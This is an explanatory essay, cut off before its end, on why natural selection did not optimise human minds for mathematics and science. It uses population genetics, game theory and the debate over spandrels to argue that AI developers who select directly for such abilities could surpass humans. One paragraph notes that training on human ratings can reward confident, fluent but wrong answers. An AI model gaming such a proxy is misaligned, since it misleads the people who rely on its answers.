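# Evolved and designed objectives: why natural selection did not tune minds for the abilities we value

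## The argument and the biology behind it

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. It shaped the human brain, which people now use for mathematics, science, reading and other work that had little effect on how many children their ancestors left. Several writers on human enhancement and on artificial intelligence (AI) conclude from this mismatch that human ability at such work is probably well short of what is possible, and that engineers who aim for that ability directly may surpass what evolution produced sooner than the long history of life would suggest.

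People can usually recognise a familiar face faster than they can multiply two numbers. In *Fast and Famous*, Barragan-Jason, Besson and colleagues (2013) flashed photographs of celebrities among photographs of strangers and told people to lift a finger whenever they saw someone famous. The fastest participants responded in about 360 to 390 milliseconds, roughly 100 to 130 of which went on the decision and the movement. People respond faster with their eyes, and Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gobbini (2015), in *Familiar Face Detection in 180ms*, found that they could reliably look to a familiar face rather than an unfamiliar one in 180 milliseconds.

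Multiplying 4,638 by 7,259 without paper is hard. Han, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Memory Updating and Mental Arithmetic*, counted at least five steps in multiplying two two-digit numbers: four single-digit products and a final sum, with the intermediate results held in memory throughout. By the same count, two four-digit numbers take seventeen steps, before any carrying, though a cheap pocket calculator multiplies them at once. *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition* tested six Oxford postgraduates in mathematics and statistics on problems such as 34 × 76, because the researchers thought the harder task they had used with a calculating prodigy was impossible for anyone else.

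The roboticist Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, attributed our weakness at arithmetic to evolutionary history rather than a shortage of hardware. By Moravec's rough estimate, a person doing arithmetic uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, but the same brain rewired as 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform early computers a millionfold. Longhand calculation is recent, whereas our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years competing to find food, escape danger and protect their offspring, all of which reward good perception.

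### Variation, heredity and fitness

Natural selection requires that individuals differ from one another, that offspring resemble their parents, on average, more than they resemble other members of the species, and that different variants leave different numbers of offspring. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions, and philosophers of biology still start from his version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's own examples. Some wolves have longer legs, so they run faster, catch more prey, avoid starvation and raise more pups. The pups inherit the long legs, so the next generation contains more long-legged wolves.

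Selection for longer legs requires all three conditions. If all wolves have the same legs, there is no difference for selection to act on. If leg length depends only on how well a pup eats, long-legged wolves do not pass their long legs on to their pups. If long-legged wolves raise no more pups than the rest, their share of the population changes only by chance. Biologists call such chance changes drift, and they matter especially in small populations. New variants come mostly from random copying errors in genes. These errors do not arise because they would be useful, and nothing in the process is guided by what might be useful to a wolf's distant descendants.

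Fitness here means expected reproductive success, rather than health or strength. The word "expected" answers the old complaint that "survival of the fittest" is circular because the fittest are defined as those who leave the most offspring. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, is to treat fitness as a propensity, like fragility. A very fit wolf can still die young in a rockfall, just as a fragile glass may never break. On this reading, the theory claims that differences in fitness make differences in offspring likely, which could be false.

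Saying exactly what the propensity is for is harder. Counting next year's offspring is not enough, as an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon shows. One organism leaves two offspring every year. Another leaves one in odd years and three in even years, so its average is also two. Suppose each generation takes a year and the parents do not survive. Over two years the steady line multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the uneven line by 1 × 3 = 3. After ten years the steady line has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ descendants and the uneven one $3^5 = 243$. (The encyclopedia entry prints 512 for the steady line, which is one doubling short.) So fitness must reflect how offspring numbers vary as well as their average. Biologists also speak of inclusive fitness, which adds an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. A gene for feeding one's sister can spread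 this way, because the sister may well carry it too.

### What a selection criterion is

If a breeder chooses which cows have calves by their milk yield, then milk yield is her selection criterion, the trait that determines which variants stay in the herd. In nature nobody chooses, but reproductive success still determines which variants become common. Whether this gives natural selection an "objective" in any serious sense is disputed. For now, it is enough that some differences between organisms affect which variants become common and others do not.

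A toy model makes this exact. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes a computer animation that starts with one blue ball and one red ball. In each generation every blue ball adds two copies of itself, and every red ball adds one. No ball ever dies. After five rounds there are 243 blue balls and 32 red ones, so blue has gone from half the population to 88 per cent of it. (Luque built the game to show that selection need not eliminate anyone. Multiplying faster is enough.)

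Write $p$ for the blue share, and $w_b$ and $w_r$ for the number of balls that each blue or red ball turns into, here 3 and 2. The blue share one generation later is

$$p' = \frac{p\,w_b}{p\,w_b + (1-p)\,w_r}$$

Starting from one half, this gives 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent, after the first round. The formula contains only the present share and the two rates of multiplication. If $w_b$ equals $w_r$, they cancel, leaving $p' = p$, so the share stays the same however much blue and red balls differ in other ways. Even great skill at algebra in the blue balls would make no difference unless it changed $w_b$.

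Traits come in bundles, though, so a trait with no effect on reproduction can still spread if it is inherited along with one that has an effect. Luque's game is a revision of a toy that the philosopher Elliott Sober used to make this point. The toy is a stack of platforms with holes that get smaller towards the bottom, and it holds balls of several sizes and colours. When it is shaken, only the smallest balls, which happen to be green, reach the bottom. The holes sort the balls by size, so in Sober's terms there was selection *for* small size and selection *of* green balls.

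Natural selection tuned human minds for whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. On this view, mathematics and science are side effects of that process, not what it optimised for.

The toy also shows why this might matter to someone who wants the side effect. Suppose you want the deepest green balls you can get. The toy will supply some green balls, but if the small balls come in several shades, shaking will not separate the deepest shade from the others, while sorting by colour would do it in one pass. The comparison has limits, since the properties of a mind are not neatly separate and a person's mathematical ability may depend on the machinery that selection worked on. People disagree about how much it does.

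### Training an AI system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, often billions, called parameters. Developers choose a training objective, a quantity computed from the network's outputs, and an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to raise or lower that quantity. In a language model's first phase of training, the objective measures how much probability the model assigned to the word that came next in a text.

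The standard procedure is gradient descent. For every parameter, it calculates whether a slight increase would make the objective better or worse, and how steeply. It then moves each parameter a little in the better direction, and repeats. Suppose a network has a single parameter $w$, and its output is $w$ times the input. The input is 2, the right answer is 6, and the objective is to make the squared error small. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to $w$ is −16, so increasing $w$ will reduce the error. With a step of one tenth of the slope, $w$ becomes 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the squared error falls to 0.64. One more step brings it below 0.03. Real training does the same with billions of parameters at once and an enormous number of examples.

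Natural selection acts on variants that arise at random, while gradient descent calculates which way to change a model. But training does not favor a change that has no effect on the training objective, just as selection does not favor a trait that has no effect on reproduction, and the argument relies on this similarity. The important difference is that people write the training objective and can change it.

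Developers can only specify objectives they can measure. They may want a model to give true and helpful answers, but they cannot measure truth and helpfulness directly, so they may train it on ratings from people who have read the answers. Such a rating is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want, and the two can differ. Someone who does not know the subject may give a high rating to an answer that is confident, fluent and wrong.

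### The argument in six steps

Here, a *wanted ability* is one that people value for its own sake or for its uses, whether or not it ever affected reproduction.

1. Selection improves a trait only so far as inherited differences in that trait affected reproduction.
2. Many wanted abilities had little effect of this kind, or cost more in reproduction than they returned.
3. So these abilities exist largely as by-products, which come along with traits that selection did favour.
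4. By-products usually leave easy improvements unmade.
5. Selecting directly for an ability can make those improvements.
6. AI developers can select directly for the abilities they want.

The argument's conclusion is that engineered systems can surpass evolved ones in these abilities, and can do so with fewer variants tried and discarded than evolution went through.

The sources come from different debates. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) consider when it is reasonable to think that medicine could improve on a healthy human body. They suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve people's formal mathematics and literacy, since there has been little selection for these skills in particular. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) considers whether AI progress will be sudden. In a passage that *Continuing the takeoffs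 debate* quotes at length, Christiano points out that chimpanzee evolution was not primarily selecting for technology or science, whereas people who build AI "will be optimizing for usefulness".

Step 1 is more secure than step 2. It nearly follows from the formula above, provided "improves" covers only improvement caused by selection for the trait itself, not by chance or by selection for some other trait. Step 2 is a claim about history, and it depends heavily on how finely one divides up abilities. Proving theorems did not help our ancestors reproduce, but reasoning and learning quickly may well have. Bostrom and colleagues contrast the lack of selection for mathematics with selection for "more general learning capabilities". If mathematics is mostly a new use of general learning, then selection did work on most of what it needs, and there may be less left to gain.

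I expect a sceptical reader to question the move from step 3 to step 4, which needs its own support. A trait that is a by-product is not necessarily poor. The green balls might all be as green as a ball can get. Step 4 holds only if some changes would improve the ability but were not selected, either because they did nothing for reproduction or because they harmed it somewhat. Step 5 then requires that the ability can improve without making something indispensable worse.

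The conclusion also covers only abilities that we want and selection neglected. It gives no reason to expect quick success at seeing, walking or handling objects, where there was both time and selection pressure for good designs to evolve. "Less search" means less than evolution needed, and since evolution went through an immense number of organisms, an engineer could need far less search and still need a great deal.

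Step 6 is weaker if the training objective is itself a proxy, because developers then select for the score and get the ability they wanted only to the extent that the two are correlated. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this "capabilities misspecification" and suggests that AI training could then repeat evolution's oversights for much the same reasons.

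## Does natural selection have an objective?

Biologists and AI researchers often say that evolution "optimises for fitness". Taken literally, this means that selection increases a quantity called fitness, much as gradient descent moves a training objective in the direction its developers chose. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, quotes ecology textbooks that assume this, but most population geneticists doubt that the assumption can be justified. The argument about the abilities we value compares what evolution selected for with what engineers select for, so it needs to hold even if the geneticists are right.

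The slogan is true in Luque's game, where blue balls triple every round and red balls double. With equal numbers of each, mean fitness is 2.5. It rises to 2.6 after one round and continues towards 3 as the proportion of blue balls grows.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let $z$ be the trait and $w$ an individual's number of offspring, and let a bar mean the population average. Then

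$$\Delta\bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w},\, z\right) + \mathrm{E}\!\left(\frac{w}{\bar w}\,\delta\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between a parent's trait and the average among its offspring. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring, and negative if they tend to have fewer. This is the part of the change that comes from selection. The other part comes from imperfect transmission, such as mutation, and parents with many offspring count for more in it. In the ball game, let $z$ be 1 for blue and 0 for red. The covariance is 0.1 and the balls copy themselves exactly, so the blue share goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

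The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so with perfect copying

$$\Delta\bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

For the balls this is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, the same rise as before. A variance is never negative, so mean fitness never falls under these assumptions. Harris (2026) derives this result in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* as a simple version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published that theorem in 1930 and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

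Perfect copying is a strong assumption, and without it mean fitness can fall. Suppose a fifth of the balls descended from blue ones come out red. Selection alone would raise blue from 50 to 60 per cent, but miscopying removes 12 percentage points, leaving 48. Mean fitness falls from 2.5 to 2.48, even though blue balls still multiply faster. A population can even settle well below the highest fitness available to it. If most mutations ruin a very fit type but barely harm a slightly less fit one, the less fit type can prevail. Harris cites experiments on viruses that support this effect, known as "survival of the flattest".

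### How selection can make a population worse off

This kind of trouble can arise without mutation. An animal's fitness often depends on what others do, and biologists use the Hawk-Dove game to study this. In the version in the University of Kentucky's *Hawks & Doves*, two animals compete for a resource worth $V$, and losing an escalated fight lowers an animal's fitness by $C$. Hawks risk injury in a fight and doves do not. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win, so each gets $(V-C)/2$ on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets $V$ and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get $V/2$ each.

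If the prize is worth 2 and an injury subtracts 4, a hawk gets −1 against a hawk and 2 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against a dove. These numbers are changes to a baseline number of offspring. If a share $p$ of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, a hawk averages $2-3p$ and a dove averages $1-p$. The two averages are equal when $p$ is one half.

| Share of hawks | Hawk's payoff | Dove's payoff | Population mean |
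|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 (for a first hawk) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.125 |

An all-dove population averages 1, but it is unstable because the first hawk to appear gets 2. Hawks then spread until they are half the population. The mean is $1-2p^2$, where $p$ is the share of hawks, so it falls as they spread and ends at 0.5. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives the general rule that if the cost exceeds the prize, the stable share of hawks is $V/C$, and the population returns to it after a disturbance. At that share, no single animal would gain by switching, even though all of them would do better in an all-dove population.

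This looks like a counterexample to Fisher's theorem, and for about forty years many geneticists thought that the theorem held only in special cases. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that they had misread it. Fisher was writing about only part of the change in mean fitness. Each variant of a gene has an *average effect*, which is roughly how much fitness would change, on average, if a random individual had one more copy of it. Now let the frequencies of the variants change while holding their average effects at the old values. The resulting change in mean fitness is

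$$\Delta_F\bar w = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar w}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the variance one gets by adding up the average effects of each individual's genes. This partial change is never negative.

The Hawk-Dove game shows what the partial change leaves out. If the share of hawks rose from 25 to 35 per cent, mean fitness at the old payoffs would rise from 0.875 to 0.925, the kind of gain Fisher's theorem measures. But everyone would also meet hawks more often, so the actual mean would fall to 0.755. Fisher classed this kind of loss as a change in the environment, although selection causes it. Price concluded that mean fitness "is about as likely to decrease under natural selection as to increase". This would not have troubled Fisher, because he measured fitness as a rate of population growth, and no species can keep that rate far from zero for long without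 dying out or covering the earth.

Researchers still disagree about whether Fisher's partial change should be called *the* effect of selection. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, thinks it is a reasonable way to isolate one cause, and compares it to gradient descent, which calculates the effect of each parameter while holding the others fixed. Birch disagrees because selection also changes genes' average effects by changing how common each gene is. Neither thinks mean fitness must rise.

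Frank's comparison is apt, but training on a fixed objective has an advantage over natural selection. Following the full gradient in small enough steps improves the objective, because the objective does not shift as the model changes. "Optimise" therefore describes this kind of training better than it describes evolution. The advantage can disappear if AI systems design their own successors. Harris models such systems, with people deciding how much computing power each system's descendants get, and finds that fitness could even fall to zero. In that model, fitness reaches its highest attainable value if it has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself.

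### Individuals as maximisers

The biologist Alan Grafen defends the maximising picture by applying it to individuals instead of populations. His "formal Darwinism" project aims to justify the common view that selection leads organisms to act as if they were maximising their fitness (Grafen 2002). The Hawk-Dove game is consistent with this view, because at the stable mix each animal does as well as it can given what the others do.

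Grafen borrows the optimisation program from economics, which consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity to maximise, and proves links between such a program and the Price equation. If every individual already follows the best available strategy, there are no differences in success for selection to act on, and no available alternative would spread. If all of them fall equally short, selection still has nothing to act on, but a better strategy would spread if it appeared. If some do better than others, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with success. A later version of the proofs covers animals that affect their relatives, with inclusive fitness as the quantity maximised. *The formal darwinism project in outline* stresses that fitness maximisation in this sense is different from a quantity that always increases as a system develops.

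The proofs are sound, but they do not show that populations reach the best strategy or stay there. Grafen's links hold even when populations fail to do so. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. If everyone in a population had exactly one copy, everyone would have the best available body. But if they mated at random, only half of their children would have one copy. A quarter would have none, and so no protection, and a quarter would have two. Birch uses a case with this structure, and also points to populations that behave like rock-paper-scissors, where each type displaces another and then gives way to a third, with no overall improvement.

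Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, conclude that the links between selection and optimality give little support to biologists who assume that animals behave close to optimally. That assumption depends on genetic obstacles being rare, or on selection eventually overcoming them. The theoretical biologist Peter Hammerstein offers a reason to accept it, comparing an evolving population to a streetcar. Genetic details hold the streetcar at several temporary stops, but new mutations eventually let it move on to a final stop, where no individual can gain by changing strategy. Birch replies that this works only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genes are flexible enough. Old problems such as seeing and moving plausibly meet these conditions better than recent ones.

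The philosopher Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines the wider habit of describing evolution in terms of agents and goals. Its main distinction, according to a review by Wilson, is between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating selection itself as an agent with aims. Biologists do the first when they call a cactus's spines part of its strategy for surviving among animals that would eat it. Okasha thinks that describing organisms this way is often justified, but that talk of selection's aims often causes confusion.

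Even for organisms, Okasha requires unity of purpose, meaning that an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. Some plants only partly meet this requirement because genes in their mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing structures) make them male-sterile, which helps those genes spread but does not benefit the plant. Wilson objects that human agents are often disunited too, so unity should be a matter of degree. Okasha also finds no general theoretical proof that selection maximises fitness, so any claim that a particular trait is close to optimal needs evidence about that trait.

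### What organisms pursue

Even if selection did maximise fitness, it would not follow that organisms try to. The evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, called organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation-executer acts on dispositions that it inherited because they helped its ancestors reproduce, and it need not pursue fitness or even have any idea of it. To explain why a woman called Susan salts her eggs, Tooby and Cosmides would ask what liking for salt people inherited, and how that liking suited the salt available in the Pleistocene, the ice-age period in which much of human evolution took place. They think it is a mistake to ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness.

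Adaptation-executers can still have goals. Tooby and Cosmides expect inherited goals to be ones such as staying warm or protecting one's infant. They also think that no computational system could have "maximise your fitness" as a goal. That is a much stronger claim, and the argument about the abilities we value does not depend on it.

*Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the phrase familiar to people who work on AI. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. The same taste now leads them to ice cream, and overeating may leave them with fewer children. Someone deliberately trying to spread their genes would not eat a cookie unless they were starving. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not change shape when its owner needs to turn a flat-head screw. The purpose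 was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. Taste buds had no designer, and people inherited them from ancestors who liked sugar and had children.

People easily mistake evolution's "goal" for the organism's, and Tooby and Cosmides discuss why in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). Selection involves feedback, since designs that reproduce well become more common, and feedback looks a lot like goal-seeking. People also naturally explain things by purposes. Even physicists, they note, will say that a muon "wants to decay".

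So there are three things to keep apart: the criterion that filters variants, the traits it favours at a given time, and the goals of the organism. In Hawk-Dove, the criterion is always the number of offspring. The favoured trait is fighting while hawks are scarce and backing down once they are more than half the population. As for the hawk's goal, it may want the food, or it may just attack whatever gets in its way. (Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, denies that fitness is the target of selection at all, but little hangs on the word "target" once the criterion and the favoured traits have separate names.)

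### Saying only what selection favours

In an online discussion of Christiano's argument about chimpanzees and AI progress, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed avoiding these confusions by no longer describing evolution with words such as "trying", "dumb" and "optimization", and talking only about what is and is not selected for. The claim then becomes that evolution was not selecting for intelligence or for "proto-culture", the beginnings of learning from one another, whereas people who build AI will select for them.

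Shah gave the analogy of a physicist who has never studied abstract algebra, needs some for a research problem, and picks it up quickly. The physicist's skill at algebra rises abruptly, but nobody would call the earlier ignorance an oversight, because the physicist had been learning physics.

Richard Ngo thought one could equally well say that evolution optimised for fitness but did it badly, since culture eventually helped humans spread over the world. Shah replied that this was unhelpful rather than wrong, and asked whether a single monkey with slightly more proto-culture than its neighbours would have more children. Shah's question is the better one because whether the trait spreads depends on how many children that monkey has, not on what its descendants might do with culture a million years later.

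The Price equation gives Shah's wording an exact meaning. Let $z$ be skill at long multiplication. If people with more of this skill had no more children than others, its covariance with fitness is zero and selection did not raise it. That is true whether mean fitness was rising, falling or cycling, so the first step of the argument does not depend on evolution maximising anything. The covariance can still be positive for a by-product, if skill at multiplication tends to come with a good memory, which helps people raise children.

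A breeder who bred only from the individuals best at multiplication would create a positive covariance between that skill and number of offspring. The average skill would rise as long as the offspring inherited enough of it. This could happen even if evolution never had a goal for the breeder, or an AI developer, to change.

Shah's wording drops an assumption that people sometimes add to the argument, that evolution has already nearly perfected whatever matters for reproduction. The hawks and doves are under strong selection throughout, yet they end up with half of what they could have had. So engineers may be able to improve abilities that selection favoured as well as those it neglected, though how much they can improve each one has to be judged separately.

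## Adaptations, by-products and traits put to new uses

Bones are strong because selection favoured strong bones. They are white because they contain a lot of calcium, but presumably no ancestor had more children for having white bones. Strength is an *adaptation*, a trait that exists because selection favoured it for what it does, while whiteness is a *by-product*, a trait that exists because it comes with an adaptation. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) uses this example and adds a third category, noise, for random differences that neither affect reproduction nor come with an adaptation.

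The third step of the argument is that many of the abilities we value are by-products. This is a claim about why those abilities exist, so it needs evidence about their history, and it does not settle how good they are.

### Spandrels and exaptations

By-products are also called spandrels, a term Gould and Lewontin (1979) took from architecture in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches, and a spandrel is the tapering triangular space left where two arches meet at a right angle. Each of the four spandrels holds a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water. Putting a dome on four arches always creates these spaces, though the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around the mosaics.

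Gould and Lewontin criticised biologists who divide an organism into traits and then look for a use for each one. Suppose blushing attracts mates, and selection therefore favoured people who blush. This would not explain why blood is red. Blood is red because haemoglobin, the protein that carries its oxygen, is red, and blood was red long before anyone blushed. The redness is a by-product, even if blushing is an adaptation that uses it.

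In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) proposed that term for traits that now help an organism survive or reproduce but that selection did not shape for that use. An exaptation may have started as an adaptation for something else, or as a by-product with no use. Feathers are the standard example. In one common account, which Gould and Vrba describe without endorsing, feathers first kept small dinosaurs warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped to catch insects, and feathers were used for flight only later. Feathers later gained another use in the black heron of Africa, which spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade that helps it see fish.

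Gould and Vrba said that a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that feathers did not evolve for flight. Fossils have since supported their view, as the earliest feathers belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly, according to Live Science's *Exaptation*. The original function of those feathers is less certain.

Selection later made feathers more aerodynamic, so a modern flight feather is an exaptation in its basic design and an adaptation in many of its details. The philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded that the distinction between the two is useless, because every adaptation developed from something that once had a different use or no use. Buss and colleagues accept that the distinction may be a matter of degree but think it is worth keeping. For example, if feathers began as insulation, that explains why they still have features that retain heat but don't help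 with flight.

Gould also counted reading and writing among the exaptations, but Buss and colleagues think he confused traits that natural selection put to a new use with traits that people did. Selection turned insulating feathers into flight feathers, whereas people chose to use their hands on keyboards. Writing is too recent for selection to have reshaped the brain around it. This affects how well a trait is likely to serve its new use, because selection can go on refining the trait, while teaching and practice can improve a skill but leave the inherited machinery much as it was.

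### Evidence for each

Buss and colleagues adopt the usual test for an adaptation, which comes from the evolutionary biologist George Williams. An adaptation should show signs of special design for solving a particular problem that ancestors faced. These signs include complexity, efficiency, precision and reliability. An eye, for example, has a lens that focuses light, a pupil that adjusts to brightness and a retina where the image falls. The more such features fit the same problem, the less likely they are to have come about by chance or as a side effect of something else.

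A plausible story about an advantage is much weaker evidence. Gould and Lewontin discuss an experiment in which David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs of mountain bluebirds, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the model and their mates most the first time. Barash's explanation was that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before there are eggs. But the males may have learned that the model was harmless, and Barash could have tested this by showing it to some males for the first time after laying. When other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates.

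By-product claims need evidence too. Someone who calls a trait a by-product should be able to identify the adaptation it comes with and explain why the two go together. This is easy for the belly button, which is the scar left by the umbilical cord that fed the fetus. It is usually harder for mental abilities. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) reports the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's view that a by-product explanation has to trace how the trait develops alongside the adaptation, so it is not the default when no use comes to mind.

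Variation can also help to tell useful traits from by-products. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher studied a pattern of diverging lines found on the shells of many kinds of clam. Some of these clams live buried in sediment, and others have a coating thick enough to hide the colours underneath. In one species that lives on the branches of hydrozoans, which are small colonial sea animals, the pattern camouflages the clam and varies much less. Presumably predators eat the clams that match their surroundings badly, whereas irregular lines do a buried clam no harm.

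### Two meanings of "function"

"The function of the heart is to pump blood" can be a statement about the past or about the present. On the historical account, which the philosopher Karen Neander defends in *Functions as Selected Effects*, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Garson illustrates the idea with zebras, whose stripes seem to deter biting flies. If striped ancestors suffered less from flies and so left more foals, the past effects of stripes help explain why zebras have them today.

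*Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) gives the other account of function. Once we choose a system and one of its capacities, the function of each part is what it contributes to that capacity. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck upright in a mosaic, where local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. Its function is to tell the time, but that does not explain how it got there. Cummins thought that pumping, likewise, explains how blood circulates but not why animals have hearts. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, thinks Cummins is probably wrong that pumping does not explain why animals have hearts. If some ancestors survived because their hearts pumped, then pumping is part of the reason their descendants, and their descendants' hearts, exist.

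Millikan regards both accounts as legitimate because they answer different questions. Only the historical one allows for malfunction. A deaf ear still has the function of hearing, because selection favoured ears for hearing. Clouds have the current-role function of producing rain in the water cycle, but a cloud that produces none has not malfunctioned.

The argument about wanted abilities needs the historical account of function, because step 1 concerns whether selection improved parts of the brain for those abilities. By Cummins's definition, if a mathematician's brain can prove theorems, some of its parts have the function of helping to prove them. This is true whether selection improved those parts for proofs over a million years or never did. Cummins's analysis becomes useful afterwards, for finding out which older mechanisms a proof depends on and what each contributes.

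### Proper and actual domains

The anthropologist Dan Sperber drew a similar distinction for the inputs to mental mechanisms. A mechanism's *proper domain* is the inputs that selection favoured it for processing, and its *actual domain* is whatever triggers it now. The proper domain of face recognition is other people's faces. Its actual domain also includes masks, portraits, cartoon faces and often just two dots above a curved line.

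The celebrity photographs that Barragan-Jason and colleagues used were also outside the proper domain, since nobody had photographs while the ability was evolving, but people still recognised them quickly. A photograph of a face reflects light in much the same pattern as the face itself, so machinery that works well on faces also works well on photographs of them. A page of algebra doesn't resemble anything our ancestors had to deal with, though reading it may use some of the same visual skills.

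### Is music an adaptation?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has called music "auditory cheesecake". Cheesecake appeals to the inherited taste for sugar and fat, and Pinker suggests that music likewise gives pleasure by stimulating abilities that evolved for other things, such as understanding speech, responding to emotional cries and controlling movement. In Sperber's terms, music would be in the actual domain of several mechanisms but not in the proper domain of any.

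Others think selection favoured music itself. Darwin suggested that it began in courtship. More recently, Patrick Savage and colleagues have argued that making music together strengthened social bonds. Samuel Mehr and colleagues have argued that music carried reliable information. In their view, a well-rehearsed group shows rivals that it can act together, and a singing parent shows an infant that the parent is paying attention.

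Music seems to occur in every human society, but this does not show that it is an adaptation, because a universal trait can be a by-product, as the belly button is. Some people speak and hear normally but cannot recognise a tune. That does not settle the question either, because brain damage can take away reading and leave speech intact, and nobody thinks reading is an adaptation. Better evidence would be some part of musical ability that suits one of the proposed uses and that speech, ordinary hearing and movement do not already require. Keeping time with a group is a candidate, though it might come from more general skills at learning and predicting sounds. The question is still open. Even if selection did favour lullabies or group singing, that would not show that it tuned human minds for composing fugues.

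### How much of human thought is by-product?

In the nineteenth century, Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, noticed the problem behind the second step of the argument. He believed that people in what he called savage societies had brains as good as those of Europeans but did not use most of their capacities. Since selection can build only for immediate use, Wallace concluded that it could not have built the human brain. His reasoning was flawed because a brain that selection built for some purposes is intricate enough to do countless other things as well, an insight Gould and Vrba credit to Darwin.

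In a 1991 article that Buss and colleagues discuss, Gould wrote that the human brain "throws up spandrels by the thousands", including religion, fine art, reading and writing, and that these by-products are a mountain beside the "adaptive molehill". He later added our knowledge that we will die to the list. Consciousness presumably evolved for other reasons, but a conscious creature that can reason about the future will work out that it is going to die.

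Pinker replied in The New York Review of Books in 1997 that natural selection must explain much of the brain. He argued that seeing in depth, grasping objects and working out what other people are thinking are very hard engineering problems, and that selection is the only known process that builds complex machinery to solve such problems. Pinker also thought it circular to explain human intelligence by our talent for finding new uses for by-products, because that talent is itself what needs explaining. He considered the brain's size a by-product of selection for more complex thinking. (*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) proposes a model in which large brains are instead a by-product of selection for more ovarian follicles.) Gould answered that a complex structure need not be an adaptation in every part, and that selection's later use of a by-product does not explain how the by-product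 arose.

Buss and colleagues side mostly with Pinker. They list thirty findings about people that came from hypotheses about adaptation, and could not find one that came from hypotheses about exaptations or spandrels. That is a fair reason for a psychologist to start by looking for adaptations, but it does not show how common by-products are. The two camps disagree less about the abilities we value than the tone of their exchange suggests. Pinker writes in his letter that, on the most popular view among evolutionary psychologists, art, music, religion and science are all spandrels. The camps mainly disagree about the mechanisms underlying these abilities, including whether general intelligence is an adaptation.

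### Why a by-product can still work well

Buss and colleagues also give the heat of a lightbulb as an example of a by-product. An old-fashioned filament bulb turns about nine tenths of its electricity into heat, though its makers wanted light. It has little room for improvement as a heater when judged by the share of its energy that becomes heat.

A by-product can work well, but we lack the usual reason to expect it to be well tuned. If a mutation makes an animal slightly worse at judging distances, the animal may fall or miss its prey, and over many generations selection tends to remove such mutations. It does not remove mutations that only make people slightly worse at long multiplication. How well a by-product works therefore depends on how closely its demands match those of the adaptations it relies on. Recognizing a face in a photograph is much like recognizing one in person, but it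 is hard to think of anything in ancestral life that required people to hold as many exact digits in mind as long multiplication does.

Mathematical skill varies a great deal between people, as one would expect if it resembled the pattern on the buried clams. But differences in schooling and practice could also explain some of this variation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

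## Three reasons an evolved ability falls short of what we want

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, propose a test for changes meant to improve human beings. If the change would really be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they think that anyone who cannot answer it should suspect a hidden drawback. Suppose a pill improves memory and has no known side effects. A good memory was presumably useful to our ancestors, so it is odd that our bodies do not already make whatever is in the pill. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories and which were also more sensitive to pain.

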